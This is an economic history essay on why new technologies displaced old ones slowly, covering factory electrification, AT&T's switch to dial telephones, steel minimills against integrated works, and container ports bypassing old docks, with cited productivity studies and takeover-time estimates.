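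Britain built its main power grid between 1929 and 1933, later than the large American networks, and its manufacturers then electrified quickly. By the end of the 1930s they had roughly caught up with American ones. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of British manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1937, which is consistent with David's argument. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year in that period, compared with more than 5% in the US during the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the gap to American schooling and to American managers' longer experience with high wages. Britain also had many old steam-powered factories, so its rapid catch-up suggests that the supply of cheap electricity was a larger obstacle than the age of its plants.

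### New mills and converted mills

Nobody collected national figures on how factories distributed their power, so the exact share of the change that came from new plants is unknown. But North Carolina published annual reports on individual factories, and Damron used them to follow 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. In that time, the share of mills with electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share with steam fell from 82% to 17%.

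New mills adopted electric power first. After 1915, they overwhelmingly opened with it, and 117 of the 136 mills that entered after 1919 used it. Of the other 19, three had bought an existing factory and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Existing factories were slower, but many converted. Among the 1,140 factories in other industries that Damron could match between 1915 and 1920, the share with electricity rose from 24% to 36%, so about one in six of those without it converted within five years. Although new mills were far more likely to choose motors, conversions must have made up a substantial part of their spread.

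It is less clear how much of the productivity gain came from conversions. Cotton mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to those that didn't, well below the 20 or 30% in the manufacturers' reports of 1901. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that partial conversions achieved little, but the two kinds of mill may have differed in other ways. Damron's records also don't show how a mill was laid out, so a mill with one motor turning its old shafts would count as fully electric.

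In other industries, established factories produced about 25% more per worker after they electrified. Yet electrified factories in general produced nearly 50% more than others, even after Damron allowed for differences in size, capital and power use. Damron attributes the gap to redesign, which was easier in a new factory. Some of the gap may exist because better-run firms were more likely to electrify.

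The evidence from the mills doesn't support every part of David's account. David and Wright stress that electric factories needed less capital per unit of output, but Damron found no significant fall in that ratio when a mill electrified. The mills used more spindles and more power per worker, but these increases explain only a little of the rise in productivity. By elimination, Damron credits most of the gain to a better arrangement of machines. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has observed it directly in these mills.

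Economic historians also disagree about why electrification took so long. Damron lists several explanations besides the cost of converting old factories: Goldfarb emphasises that motors did not yet suit some industries, Woolf the price of purchased electricity, and Atkeson and Kehoe the time firms needed to learn. Damron's own evidence points to the grid and to finance. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away. Corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use it than individual owners, but the evidence on finance is fairly weak because the gap shrinks to about three points between firms in the same industry with the same amount of capital.

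Sunk cost does seem to have mattered. Steam-powered mills were more likely to convert to electricity than water-powered ones, because an existing water wheel cost very little to run. Salter's comparison of running cost with full cost would predict this. Early adopters of electricity could also get stuck with their first electric equipment, which was by then a sunk cost. Devine found that utilities had more trouble selling power to manufacturers that had already built their own generators than to those building new factories.

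Regions could gain from having less to replace. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina, where the textile industry had grown late, bought 77% of their power as electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

### What depended on the telephone operator

In 1900, operators at a telephone exchange connected calls by hand. When a light on the switchboard showed that someone wanted to make a call, an operator asked for the number and plugged in a wire to connect it. If the call was for another exchange, she usually passed it to a second operator, who rang the person at the other end. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. In 1920, about two-thirds of the US telephone industry's workers were operators, and most of them were young women.

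Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. Small independent telephone companies began to install it, especially in rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T's early trials showed no significant savings, and its operators were already fast and accurate. The company kept testing automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907, and in 1917 it advised its regional companies to adopt it in large cities. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

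AT&T had plenty of capital, a factory that made its equipment and engineers who had studied the technology for years, advantages that slow adopters usually lack. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T was slow to automate because so many of its other activities depended on the operator. The table summarises some of the changes that an automatic exchange required.

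| Activity | With operators | With automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a call | The caller tells the operator an exchange name and a number | The caller dials, using letters on the dial for the exchange name |
| Telephones and directories | Telephones need no dial | Every customer needs a new telephone and directory |
| Billing | The operator times the call and writes a ticket | Other staff take over these tasks |
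| Help and emergencies | The operator who answers can help | The exchange needs new ways to reach information and emergency services |
| Equipment | Switchboards suited to manual calls | New machinery and wiring, and sometimes a new building |
| Costs and prices | Wages rise with the number of calls | More of the cost is fixed, and regulators must approve any change in price |

The system might not have been feasible without the letters on the dial. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, and the letters let them dial the first three letters of that name, followed by the number. AT&T also had to make switchboards that could pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges, because it could not convert the whole country at once. It used newspapers, radio and demonstrations to teach people to dial, and some customers resented having to do the operator's work.

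Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched to dial and compared them with census records. In towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by almost half after the switch, and total employment in the industry fell by about 30%. The number of clerks and mechanics grew, and electrical engineers replaced some electricians. These figures confirm that the switch to dial affected much more than the switchboard, but they don't establish which of the other adjustments had delayed it.

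### Automating one task or all of them

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a cheaper machine may not be worth installing on its own. A firm carries out *n* activities, such as billing and customer service. Each involves a task of its own and also a task common to all of them, which for AT&T was connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the cost of the activity by α/2. The activity also costs β less if both tasks use the same technology, whether that is manual or automatic, because they then fit together. If the activity would otherwise cost 1, there are three main possibilities:

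- With both tasks manual, it costs 1 − β.
- With only the common task automated, it costs 1 − α/2.
- With both tasks automated, it costs 1 − α − β.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The manual system then costs 0.85. Automating only the common task raises the cost to 0.90, because the firm loses more from the poor fit than it saves by replacing a worker with a cheaper machine. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm must pay for *n* + 1 investments instead of one, or eleven if there are ten activities. If the firm can't yet recover the cost of these investments, it does best to change nothing.

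In general, automating the common task alone can't be profitable if β is greater than α/2. A firm in that position may appear to ignore a good technology for years and then change almost everything at once. The change can come when the firm's market has grown enough to cover the investments, or when the new machines have become better or cheaper. The model could also describe a factory, with the power source as the common task and the layout and machine tools as the other tasks.

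Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate α or β for AT&T, so their model shows that a poor fit could have caused the delay, but not how much of it. Automatic switches also weren't good enough at first. AT&T needed about another decade after 1907 to get them to match operators on speed and accuracy, and any firm would have had to wait for that improvement.

### Why large cities came first

AT&T had converted 32% of its network to dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Converting the remaining 40% took another 38 years. The last manual exchange closed in June 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, California, which had only about 2,000 people.

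Manual switching became harder as a city grew. With *Q* subscribers there are *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. Operators had to learn more exchange names, reach more positions on the switchboard and pass more calls to one another. AT&T also worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections. If automation lowers the cost of each one from *c* to *c*′, it saves about

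(*c* − *c*′)*Q*² / 2

A town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city would then save only a hundredth as much. If *F* is the fixed cost of the change, automation pays only when *Q* is larger than √(2*F* / (*c* − *c*′)). Because of the square root, automation reaches smaller towns slowly. To halve the smallest size of town worth converting, engineers would have to quadruple the saving per connection or cut the fixed cost by three-quarters.

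The order of conversion fits this fairly well. By 1940, AT&T had wholly or partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of smaller ones. More than two-fifths of Americans lived in rural areas at the time, so many small exchanges still had to be converted. Rising wages and a shortage of operators also appear in AT&T's records, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities with tighter labour markets changed sooner.

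The formula probably exaggerates the advantage of large cities, because people call only a few of the numbers they could. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the US grew about tenfold, but calls grew only about sixfold. The formula also doesn't fit the independents' rural exchanges. Their switches replaced few manual connections, but they let a village make calls at night without paying an operator to stay on duty.

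### Whether competition would have been faster

AT&T was a monopoly for most of this period, but that alone may not explain its slowness. Regulators limited its profits to a set return on its capital, so it had less to gain from cutting costs. But the same rule rewarded investment in expensive equipment, and AT&T's companies often raised their prices to pay for dial service. They also needed automatic switching to keep growing.

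Feigenbaum and Gross point out that automation took just as long in other countries. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia did so in 1912 and 1991. American regulation is therefore an unlikely cause of the slow pace. The comparison is much weaker evidence about competition, because the British and Australian networks were state monopolies. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation by leaving each company with fewer customers to share the fixed cost. They base this partly on a study of cement plants, which were less likely to install efficient kilns when they had more competitors.

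A rival could not have replaced AT&T's exchanges the way a new cotton mill could replace an old one. The mill could sell cloth to the same buyers whatever powered its looms. A new telephone company needed its customers to be able to call AT&T's customers, and in the early years AT&T had refused to connect its lines to companies outside its system.

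## Steel: small scrap-fed mills against integrated works

A builder who buys steel reinforcing bars has little reason to care which furnace they came from, so a new steel mill can take orders from an old one without connecting to it. American minimills, which melt scrap in electric arc furnaces, have been taking business from much larger integrated works since about 1960. Worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* reports that electric furnaces produced 71.3% of US steel in 2025. The minimills succeeded in bypassing the integrated works, but it took more than half a century. Meanwhile, the owners of integrated works replaced their own steelmaking furnaces much faster, mostly without moving to new sites.

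### Two ways to make steel

An integrated works starts from iron ore, in which the iron is bound to oxygen:

1. Coke ovens bake coal without air, leaving coke, which is mostly carbon.
2. In a blast furnace, the coke burns in hot air and strips the oxygen from the ore. Limestone carries off impurities as slag. The product is liquid pig iron, which contains too much carbon to be useful as steel.
3. A basic oxygen furnace blows oxygen into the pig iron, usually with some scrap added, and burns off most of the carbon.
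4. Casting machines and rolling mills turn the liquid steel into sheet, bars and other products.

A minimill doesn't need coke ovens or a blast furnace because the iron in scrap has already been separated from the oxygen in its ore. An electric arc melts the scrap, operators adjust the chemistry, and the mill casts and rolls the steel.

Without a blast furnace, a mill can be much smaller. Tarr's *The Minimum Optimal Scale Steel Plant in the Mid-1970's* reports a consensus that an efficient integrated works for sheet needed to make about 4 million tons a year in the mid-1960s. By the mid-1970s, the figure for a basic oxygen shop was about 6 million. In 2025, a company began building a minimill in southern California to make 450,000 tonnes of reinforcing bar a year. Tuck's *Iron and Steel* (2026) counts eight active integrated sites and 102 minimills in the US. Based on their shares of output,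 an integrated site makes an average of about 2.9 million tonnes a year and a minimill about 0.6 million.

Minimills also need less capital. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) gives average assets and sales for both kinds of plant from US Census records. Integrated plants had about $1.07 of assets per dollar of yearly sales, and minimills about $0.67. These figures are rough because the asset records stop in 1992, while the sales records continue past that year. The gap in assets per tonne was probably wider, because integrated works made more of the expensive products.

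Small mills can also be built faster. Bethlehem Steel began building its Burns Harbor works in Indiana in the early 1960s and first made steel there in 1969, although its rolling mills had opened several years earlier. Nucor, a minimill company, took about two years to build a sheet mill at Crawfordsville, Indiana, which opened in 1989. A company could therefore enter the industry with one small mill in one region, while a new integrated works needed billions of dollars and a market for millions of tons.

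### From reinforcing bars to sheet

Before the 1960s, steelmakers used arc furnaces mainly for speciality steels. Minimills used them to make cheap, thick products such as reinforcing bars, for which scrap was good enough. The table shows minimills' share of US sales in three product groups, from Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's data.

| Product | 1977 | 1982 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled bars, plates and shapes | 24% | 40% | 68% | 81% |
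| Ingots and semi-finished steel | 27% | 40% | 59% | – |
| Hot-rolled sheet | – | – | 15% | – |

Minimills found the sheet market harder to enter. Conventional casting machines make slabs 20 to 25 cm thick, and rolling these down to a few millimetres takes a long row of powerful machines that a small mill makes too little steel to keep in use. Crawfordsville cast slabs only about 5 cm thick, so it needed far less rolling equipment. But car makers and other buyers of sheet wanted purer steel than scrap easily provides. Eight years after Crawfordsville opened, minimills still had only about 15% of the market for hot-rolled sheet, though their share then rose substantially.

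*Crude Steel Production in 2015* (Wright, 2016) reports that arc furnaces made 18.4% of US steel in 1973, overtook basic oxygen furnaces in 2002 and reached 62.7% in 2015. A Fisher-Pry curve through the shares for 1973 and 2025 gives a takeover time of about 95 years if arc furnaces eventually make all US steel, or about 70 years if their share levels off at 80%. Both curves pass within about four percentage points of the shares in between, so the data don't show which ceiling is right. For hot-rolled bars alone, the minimills' shares in 1977 and 2002 give a takeover time of about 42 years.

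The arc furnace's share somewhat overstates the minimills' early progress because it also includes speciality steel and steel from arc furnaces inside integrated works. *Technology and Steel Industry Competitiveness* (1980), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the minimills' share at about 13% around 1980. It forecast that they could nearly double this share within ten years if they could get enough scrap and electricity.

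Arc furnaces' share also rose because the industry shrank. Between 1973 and 2025, their yearly output grew by about 33 million tonnes, while output from other furnaces fell by about 88 million. Arc furnaces replaced less than half of what the integrated works lost. Imports and weaker demand must explain much of the rest, and better casting, which wastes less steel, reduced the amount that mills had to melt. The comparison exaggerates the decline because 1973 was a peak year. But if total output had stayed at its 1973 level, the arc furnaces' 2025 output would be about 43% of the total instead of 71%.

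### What the plant records show

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker followed individual US steel plants from 1963 to 2002. They classified the plants mostly by their inputs and products. A plant that bought coal for coke was integrated, and one whose materials included a large share of scrap was a minimill. No plant switched types. However, about 9% of companies owned both kinds of plant, and these companies produced 43% of the industry's output, so an incumbent company could bypass its own works.

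To compare the plants, they estimated how output depends on materials (*m*), labour (*l*) and capital (*k*). With everything in logarithms, the estimate was

*q* = 0.68*m* + 0.27*l* + 0.08*k* + ω

where ω is the plant's productivity, meaning the output that its inputs don't explain. A simple regression would be misleading, because managers of productive plants buy more inputs and unproductive plants tend to close and leave the data. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used each plant's investment to infer how productive its managers knew it to be, and also modelled which plants would survive. They corrected for prices too, since sheet sells for more than bars and would otherwise make integrated plants look more productive than they were.

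On this measure, minimills were 7.5% more productive on average. The industry's overall productivity rose 22% between 1963 and 2002, and the table breaks down that growth.

| Source of productivity growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Minimills taking market share from integrated plants | 23% |
| Rising productivity of minimills | 28% |
| Closures, openings and shifts of output among integrated plants | 30% |
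| Improvement inside continuing integrated plants | 19% |

The paper's abstract attributes a third of the growth to displacement, but the detailed calculation gives the 23% in the table. That figure depends heavily on the method. A simple regression gives 10%, because it estimates a smaller advantage for minimills, about 2%.

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute the first three sources, which make up 81% of the growth, to minimills. The third is the least certain. They argue that minimills drove the weaker integrated plants out of the market for bars, which left the more productive sheet makers. Among integrated plants operating in 1963, those that made only sheet were 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than those that made no sheet. However, this estimate comes from only 78 plants and becomes less clear after adjusting for their size and productivity. Collard-Wexler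 and De Loecker also estimate that rising imports could explain up to a third of the industry's productivity growth.

By 2002, the average integrated plant was about as productive as the average minimill. Improvements inside integrated plants account for 9.3 of the 24.3 percentage points of productivity growth in integrated production, according to Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's figures. They write that these improvements did not drive the recovery, and closures and shifts in output did contribute more, but 9.3 points is still a large gain for plants that were supposedly obsolete.

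Between 1973 and 2002, 65 integrated plants left the industry. At least 82 minimills opened between 1973 and 1992, and at least 43 closed by 2002. Many of the minimills opened in the 1980s, when the industry was contracting severely. They therefore had to push prices down until old works closed, rather than outgrow them in a rising market as the share formula for a fast-growing capital stock would suggest. The real price of steel fell by about half between 1982 and 2000, and bar and ingot prices dropped earlier and further than sheet prices.

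### Why the replacement stayed partial

Minimills depend on earlier steel production for their scrap. EUWID's *Scrap use in global steel production rises in 2025* cites an estimate that the world uses about 630 million tonnes of scrap a year. World steel production was 1,849 million tonnes in 2025, so even if every tonne of scrap became a tonne of steel, about two-thirds of the total would still have to come from ore. An arc furnace can also melt direct reduced iron, which producers make from ore without a blast furnace, but this iron has usually cost more than scrap.

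Scrap also limits which grades of steel a minimill can make. It often contains copper from wiring and motors, which is hard to remove and can make the steel crack during rolling. Minimills that make high-grade sheet therefore use cleaner scrap or dilute ordinary scrap with pig iron or direct reduced iron, at extra cost. Some of that pig iron comes from blast furnaces, so these mills still depend partly on the older process.

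Under Salter's rule, sunk costs kept many integrated works open after building new ones had stopped making sense. Sunk costs protect a works less when its blast furnace needs a new lining or its coke ovens wear out, because the owner then has to spend new money. According to the Sloan Steel Industry Competitiveness Study, which drew on advice from steel companies, new investment in this front end of an integrated works is hard to justify. Owners can also stop production without demolishing the plant. Tuck reports that in 2025 one company halted a 2.7-million-tonne mill in Illinois but was expected to keep it ready to restart, while another restarted an idle blast furnace in Ohio. US tariffs on imported steel doubled to 50% that June, which probably makes such plants more attractive to keep.

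The share of electric steelmaking varies enormously between countries. These are worldsteel's figures for 2025:

| Country or region | Share of steel from electric furnaces |
|---|---|
| Iran | 91.9% |
| United States | 71.3% |
| India | 57.7% |
| European Union | 45.8% |
| Japan | 25.8% |
| China | 10.6% |
| World | 30.3% |

China makes just over half the world's steel, so it greatly lowers the global share made in electric furnaces. Outside China, that share is about 52%. The US has been discarding cars, machines and buildings for generations, and has more scrap than its own mills use. China built most of its steel industry after 2000, when it had little old steel to melt, and much of the steel it has made since is still in use in buildings and bridges. Its supply of scrap should grow as more of that steel reaches the end of its life, but its blast furnaces are relatively young, so their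 owners will still have a reason to run them.

Scrap supply explains only part of the spread of electric furnaces. Iran has a high electric share because it has cheap natural gas for making direct reduced iron. India already makes most of its steel in electric furnaces, yet S&P Global reports that it added blast-furnace capacity in 2025 without retiring any. In a growing market, companies can build new plants of the old type alongside those using the new technology. The same report describes China retiring 40 million tonnes a year of older blast-furnace capacity while developing new basic oxygen furnaces.

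### A faster change inside the old works

The basic oxygen furnace was itself a new technology in the 1950s. It refined a batch of pig iron in about 40 minutes, while the open-hearth furnaces most steelmakers then used took six to eight hours. An Austrian company first used the new furnace commercially in 1952. Maly (1987), in *Company Size, Age and Innovation Activity in the Steel Industry*, notes that only companies with integrated plants could adopt it. They already had blast furnaces to supply its liquid iron and mills to roll its steel. They needed a new furnace building and an oxygen supply, but could keep the rest of the works, its suppliers and its customers.

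Large American companies were still slow to adopt basic oxygen furnaces. ASM International recounts that a small company in Michigan installed the first one in the US in 1954. Four years later, Bethlehem spent $200 million on a new open-hearth shop at Sparrows Point in Maryland. Early basic oxygen furnaces were small, and in Japan they were at first no more productive than open hearths, so Bethlehem's decision was more reasonable than it looks now.

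The basic oxygen furnace's share of all US steel then rose from 17% in 1965 to 48% in 1970. By 1973, it made 68% of the steel that came from either basic oxygen furnaces or open hearths. If arc furnaces made about a tenth of US steel in 1965, the comparable share that year was 19%. A rise from 19% to 68% in eight years implies a takeover time of about 16 years, which falls between Fisher and Pry's 10.5 years and the 20 given by Grubler and colleagues.

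The last open hearths took much longer to close. In the 1960s, Pisher argued in *The Competitive Open Hearth* that shops which had improved their furnaces with oxygen could stay economic for many years, although nobody was likely to build new ones. Salter's rule would predict this, and US companies made open-hearth steel until 1991. Among Canada's three large integrated steelmakers, Dofasco closed its last open hearth in 1960 and Algoma in 1973, while Stelco still had some in 1978. One of the main differences between the three was how committed they already were to the open hearth.

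Japan adopted basic oxygen furnaces faster than the US, and they already made 55% of its steel in 1965. Its steel production grew sevenfold in about two decades, mostly through new works, while US production grew 20%. Japan's lead therefore owes a good deal to new construction, although the US could make the same change largely within existing works.

| Change in the US | Years of data | Takeover time (years) |
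|---|---|---|
| Basic oxygen furnace for open hearth | 1965–1973 | 16 |
| Minimills in hot-rolled bars | 1977–2002 | 42 |
| Arc furnaces in all steel, levelling off at 80% | 1973–2025 | 70 |
| Arc furnaces in all steel, reaching 100% | 1973–2025 | 95 |

The conversion was several times faster than the bypass, even though a minimill takes only about two years to build. But the basic oxygen furnace replaced only one stage of production, the works already had nearly all the complements it needed, and it cut the time per batch by roughly 90%. Minimills replaced the whole route from ore to steel with a much smaller advantage in productivity, and their operators had to find scrap and learn to make each product in turn. Given these differences, conversion may not be faster in general. The comparison does show that quick construction is not enough for quick replacement when the new plants can't yet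 make everything the old ones do, or when the old ones are still cheap to run.

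## Container shipping: new ports instead of rebuilt docks

Containers carried about 20% of the British trade suitable for them in 1967 and about 80% by 1973 (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*). A Fisher-Pry curve through those shares gives a takeover time of nine or ten years, or about seven if the share was levelling off at 85%. Minimills took several times as long to displace integrated steelworks, although both changes depended on new sites. Containers bypassed the old docks and their workers but used existing roads, railways and shipping companies.

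### From sacks and crates to boxes

Before 1956, most goods other than bulk commodities such as oil and grain travelled as "break-bulk" cargo. Gangs of dockers moved barrels, sacks and crates one by one between the ship, a shed on the pier, and a truck or train. Ships often spent two-thirds of their time in port. At San Francisco, unloading a ship took 7 to 10 days, according to a port report cited in *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024). According to a 1964 estimate, the ports at either end accounted for almost half the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France, while the ocean crossing accounted for only about a quarter.

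Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company in North Carolina, wanted to send goods from door to door without repacking them. In April 1956 his converted tanker, the *Ideal-X*, carried 58 containers from Newark to Houston. The historian Marc Levinson, whom Postrel quotes in *The Container That Changed the World*, says McLean saw that "the customer doesn't care how you're shipping the goods". Drexler's idea of a bypass also depends on customers not caring about the method.

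McLean's first cranes had been designed for other work. The first purpose-built container crane, which began operating in January 1959, could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what an average gang of dockers could move. SPUR's *The Decline of the Port* (1999) gives a smaller improvement of up to 24-fold, from 25 tons an hour per gang to as much as 600.

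The table shows some effects of containerization on ports and voyages. The figures for time in port come from a study of one unnamed port, cited by Ducruet and colleagues. The other figures come from a 1972 consultants' study, cited by Bernhofen and colleagues.

| Measure | Before containers | With containers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a ship spent in port | 8 days | 11 hours |
| Productivity of dock labour, UK and Europe | 1.7 tons an hour | 30 tons an hour |
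| Journey between Europe and Australia | 70 days | 34 days |
| Insurance on that route | £0.24 a ton | £0.04 a ton |
| Cost of capital tied up in goods, Hamburg to Sydney | £2 a ton | £1 a ton |

Faster loading also changed which ships were worth building. Suppose a ship spends 10 days at sea and 20 in port on each voyage. If faster loading cuts its time in port to 2 days, the voyage takes 12 days instead of 30, and the ship can make 2.5 times as many voyages a year. An expensive ship is a much better investment if it is usually at sea. The average new container ship was about five times as large in 1990 as in 1960, and larger ships needed deeper water.

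It is less clear how much cheaper shipping became. Greenwald's *The Political Economy of Containerization* puts dockside costs in New York at up to 50% of the total in 1950 and about 1% by 1975. If other costs had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by up to about half. But *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) cites two studies that found only a small decline in shipping rates. Higher oil prices in the 1970s explain part of the discrepancy. The rates also leave out much of the benefit, such as faster delivery and less theft.

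### Agreements on boxes and jobs

McLean's company used 35-foot containers, the longest that trucks could carry on US highways, while other companies chose smaller ones that suited their cargo. Using different sizes worked on routes that one company controlled, and by the early 1960s container services were well established between the US mainland and Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. But it made little sense for a railway or a foreign port to buy equipment for containers of every size.

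In 1961, the US Federal Maritime Board set standard container sizes of 8 feet wide, 8 feet high, and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long. It gave construction subsidies only to container ships designed for those sizes. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the same lengths in 1964, along with some smaller European sizes, and agreed rules on strength and lifting in 1965. Container services across the Atlantic began in 1966. Leasing companies could then expand their fleets, and shippers could rent containers instead of buying them.

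The order of events suggests that common standards were a missing complement, at least for international trade. Their absence can't explain the whole ten-year wait after the *Ideal-X*, because many people in the industry also doubted that containers would be more than a niche business. Military demand helped once the standards were in place. By 1970, half of US military cargo on critical routes to Vietnam went by container. The ships came back with empty containers, and Levinson argues that this spare capacity helped containers spread in East Asia.

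Employers also needed the dockers' consent, since a strike could close a port. In 1960, the dockers' union and employers on the US West Coast agreed that employers could bring in new machines in return for a contract meant to protect the dockers' safety and livelihoods (Carlsson and Stallone, *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, 1996). The first container crane was already working by then, but some of the savings depended on the agreement, according to Bay Crossings' *Thinking Inside the Cargo Box*.

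*Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006) describes a concession that New York's dockers won in 1969. Union members would pack and unpack containers that held several shipments if the shipments started or ended within 50 miles of the port. But the rule covered only a fifth of the port's container traffic, so it saved few of the jobs that containers were eliminating.

### Three pairs of ports

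**New York and New Jersey.** In 1960, Manhattan and Brooklyn unloaded over 75% of the cargo entering the New York area, as Orszag recounts in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*. By 1970, almost two-thirds came through New Jersey, where the Port of New York Authority had developed large terminals at Newark and Elizabeth. If New Jersey handled nearly all the rest in 1960, these shares imply a takeover time of about 25 years. New York City had kept control of its piers and continued to invest in them. In 1963 it rebuilt a terminal on Manhattan's west side at considerable cost, but the terminal was effectively unusable by the mid-1970s and is now a sports complex.

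Containers took business from Manhattan piers that already faced competition from cheaper conventional docks. In 1963, a city council on port development estimated that handling general cargo cost $10 a ton in New York and $5 in Baltimore.

**San Francisco and Oakland.** The shipping company Matson could not find room for its container system in San Francisco, where it had its headquarters, so it built the 1959 crane across the bay in Alameda. Oakland, next to Alameda, won $30 million in federal development grants for port improvements in the mid to late 1960s. It overtook San Francisco in tonnage in 1969 and was the world's second-largest container port by 1970, after New York, according to Rodrigue's *The Dawn of Containerization*.

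San Francisco's cargo fell from 5.3 million tons in 1964 to 1.7 million in 1977, and its shipping-related jobs fell from 23,000 in 1964 to 11,000 in 1978. City officials blamed the federal grants to Oakland, but San Francisco had been losing ground since 1947, and Oakland had gained on it even before building container terminals. The port also misjudged demand. FoundSF's *New Facilities on Southern Waterfront 1967-1972* recounts that San Francisco built modern piers in those years, assuming that non-container shipping would remain important.

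London's docks handled a large part of British trade for centuries, but lost it to Tilbury, further down the Thames, and Felixstowe, on the east coast. The East India Docks closed in 1967 and the Royal Docks, the last of the large docks upstream, in 1981. Cargo also quickly became concentrated in fewer ports. In 1965, ships on the route from Europe to Australia loaded at any of 11 European ports. By 1972, they used only Hamburg, Rotterdam and Tilbury.

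The Port of London Authority owned Tilbury and also ran the old docks upstream, so it could keep some of the business those docks lost. Some steel companies were in a similar position because they owned both minimills and integrated works.

### Why the old piers were hard to convert

San Francisco's "finger piers" stuck out into the bay like the teeth of a comb, so that many ships could tie up close to the city. Containers need a long, strong wharf for the cranes and a large open yard behind it. A finger pier has water on three sides, and the land behind San Francisco's piers was already full of offices, streets and tourists. SPUR lists other obstacles:

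- Columns inside the pier sheds got in the way of cargo.
- The strips of pier beside the ships suited railway wagons, but trucks could hardly turn on them.
- Most rail freight to and from the east had to cross the bay by ferry, while Oakland's four railways ran directly inland.
- The state of California owned the port until 1969, and voters elsewhere had little reason to approve bonds for a port that competed with their own.

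The port of Seattle did convert to containers, but its area quadrupled between 1961 and 1973. Ducruet and colleagues found that it used almost twice as much land per ton of cargo as before. Across a sample of port cities, new terminals opened about 9 km further from the city centre than the old ones, while existing ports expanded outwards by about 1 km.

Sunk costs protected old docks less than they protected old steelworks. An owner who had already paid for a pier could charge low fees, but the shipping company still had to pay for a gang of dockers and a ship that stood idle for days. By the 1960s, time at the dock accounted for as much as 75% of the cost of sending break-bulk goods by sea, so even free use of the pier would often not have offset it.

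Many port authorities nevertheless survived. Of the ten largest US ports for foreign trade in 1955, all but Manhattan and Newport News adopted containers, although only Norfolk and Los Angeles are still in the top ten. Building a new terminal along the coast was much easier for an authority than converting a pier in the middle of a city.

### What the container left in place

The old dockside sheds, the cranes that served them and most of the dockers' work became unnecessary. Much of the transport system stayed:

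| Part of the system | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Roads | Trucks carried the boxes on existing highways, whose limits on length shaped the first containers |
| Railways | They added container terminals and special trains to existing lines |
| Shipping companies | Established firms such as Matson and American President Lines bought or planned container ships |
| Customs | Officials still had to clear the cargo, though it now arrived in sealed boxes |
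| Factories and shops | They could keep their suppliers and customers |

This made the bypass much smaller than the change from canals to railways, which required a whole new network. By 1972, container trains in Britain linked the port for one East Asia service to six inland terminals. Eleven European railways formed a joint company in 1967 to carry containers across the continent. Landlocked Austria and Switzerland could use the system through rail terminals.

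Shipping companies paid for much of the early equipment themselves, because ports such as London and New York were reluctant to spend heavily on something unproven. Some companies had to start from small, little-known ports and install their own cranes. Other ports then began to compete for their business. Between 1966 and 1983, 122 of the 157 countries in Bernhofen and colleagues' data started handling containers at a port or railway terminal.

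### Effects on trade and on port cities

Bernhofen and colleagues tried to measure how much containers increased trade. They followed trade in about 500 types of product from 1962 to 1990, mostly at five-year intervals. In simplified form, their equation is

Δ ln *x* = β₁ Δ*cont* + β₂ Δ*cont* · *prod* + controls

where *x* is the trade between two countries in one product. The variable *cont* switches from 0 to 1 once both countries have container facilities, and *prod* is 1 if German engineers judged in 1968 that the product could go in a container. The controls include trade agreements and the general growth of each country's trade.

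Among 22 industrialised countries, the effects captured by β₁ added up to 2.595 over 15 years, an increase in trade of about 1,240% (exp(2.595) ≈ 13.4). β₂ was 0.161, so trade in products that suited containers grew only 17.4% more than trade in other products between the same countries.

The larger estimate is a poor guide to the growth of trade as a whole, because it gives a tiny flow of one product the same weight as a huge one. World trade grew about 7.5-fold in real terms from the early 1960s to 1990, from all causes combined. Countries may also have adopted containers because their trade was already growing. Bernhofen and colleagues found no sign of this among the industrialised countries in their main calculation, but the result did not hold up in all their other tests. In the full sample, trade was already growing faster before containers arrived. They consider the comparison between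 products more convincing, but it misses any benefit that all products shared, such as better railways. The true effect could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates.

Places that were growing anyway had more reason to build a container port, so Brooks and colleagues used the depth of US ports before containerization to estimate the effect of container ports on population. Water deeper than about 30 feet was of little use to the ships of the early 1950s, but it later made a container port cheaper to build. They estimate that by 2010, counties within 100 km of a container port had about 70% more people than they would have had without it. The effect disappeared beyond about 300 km and was concentrated in counties that started with few people and little manufacturing, where land was probably cheap.

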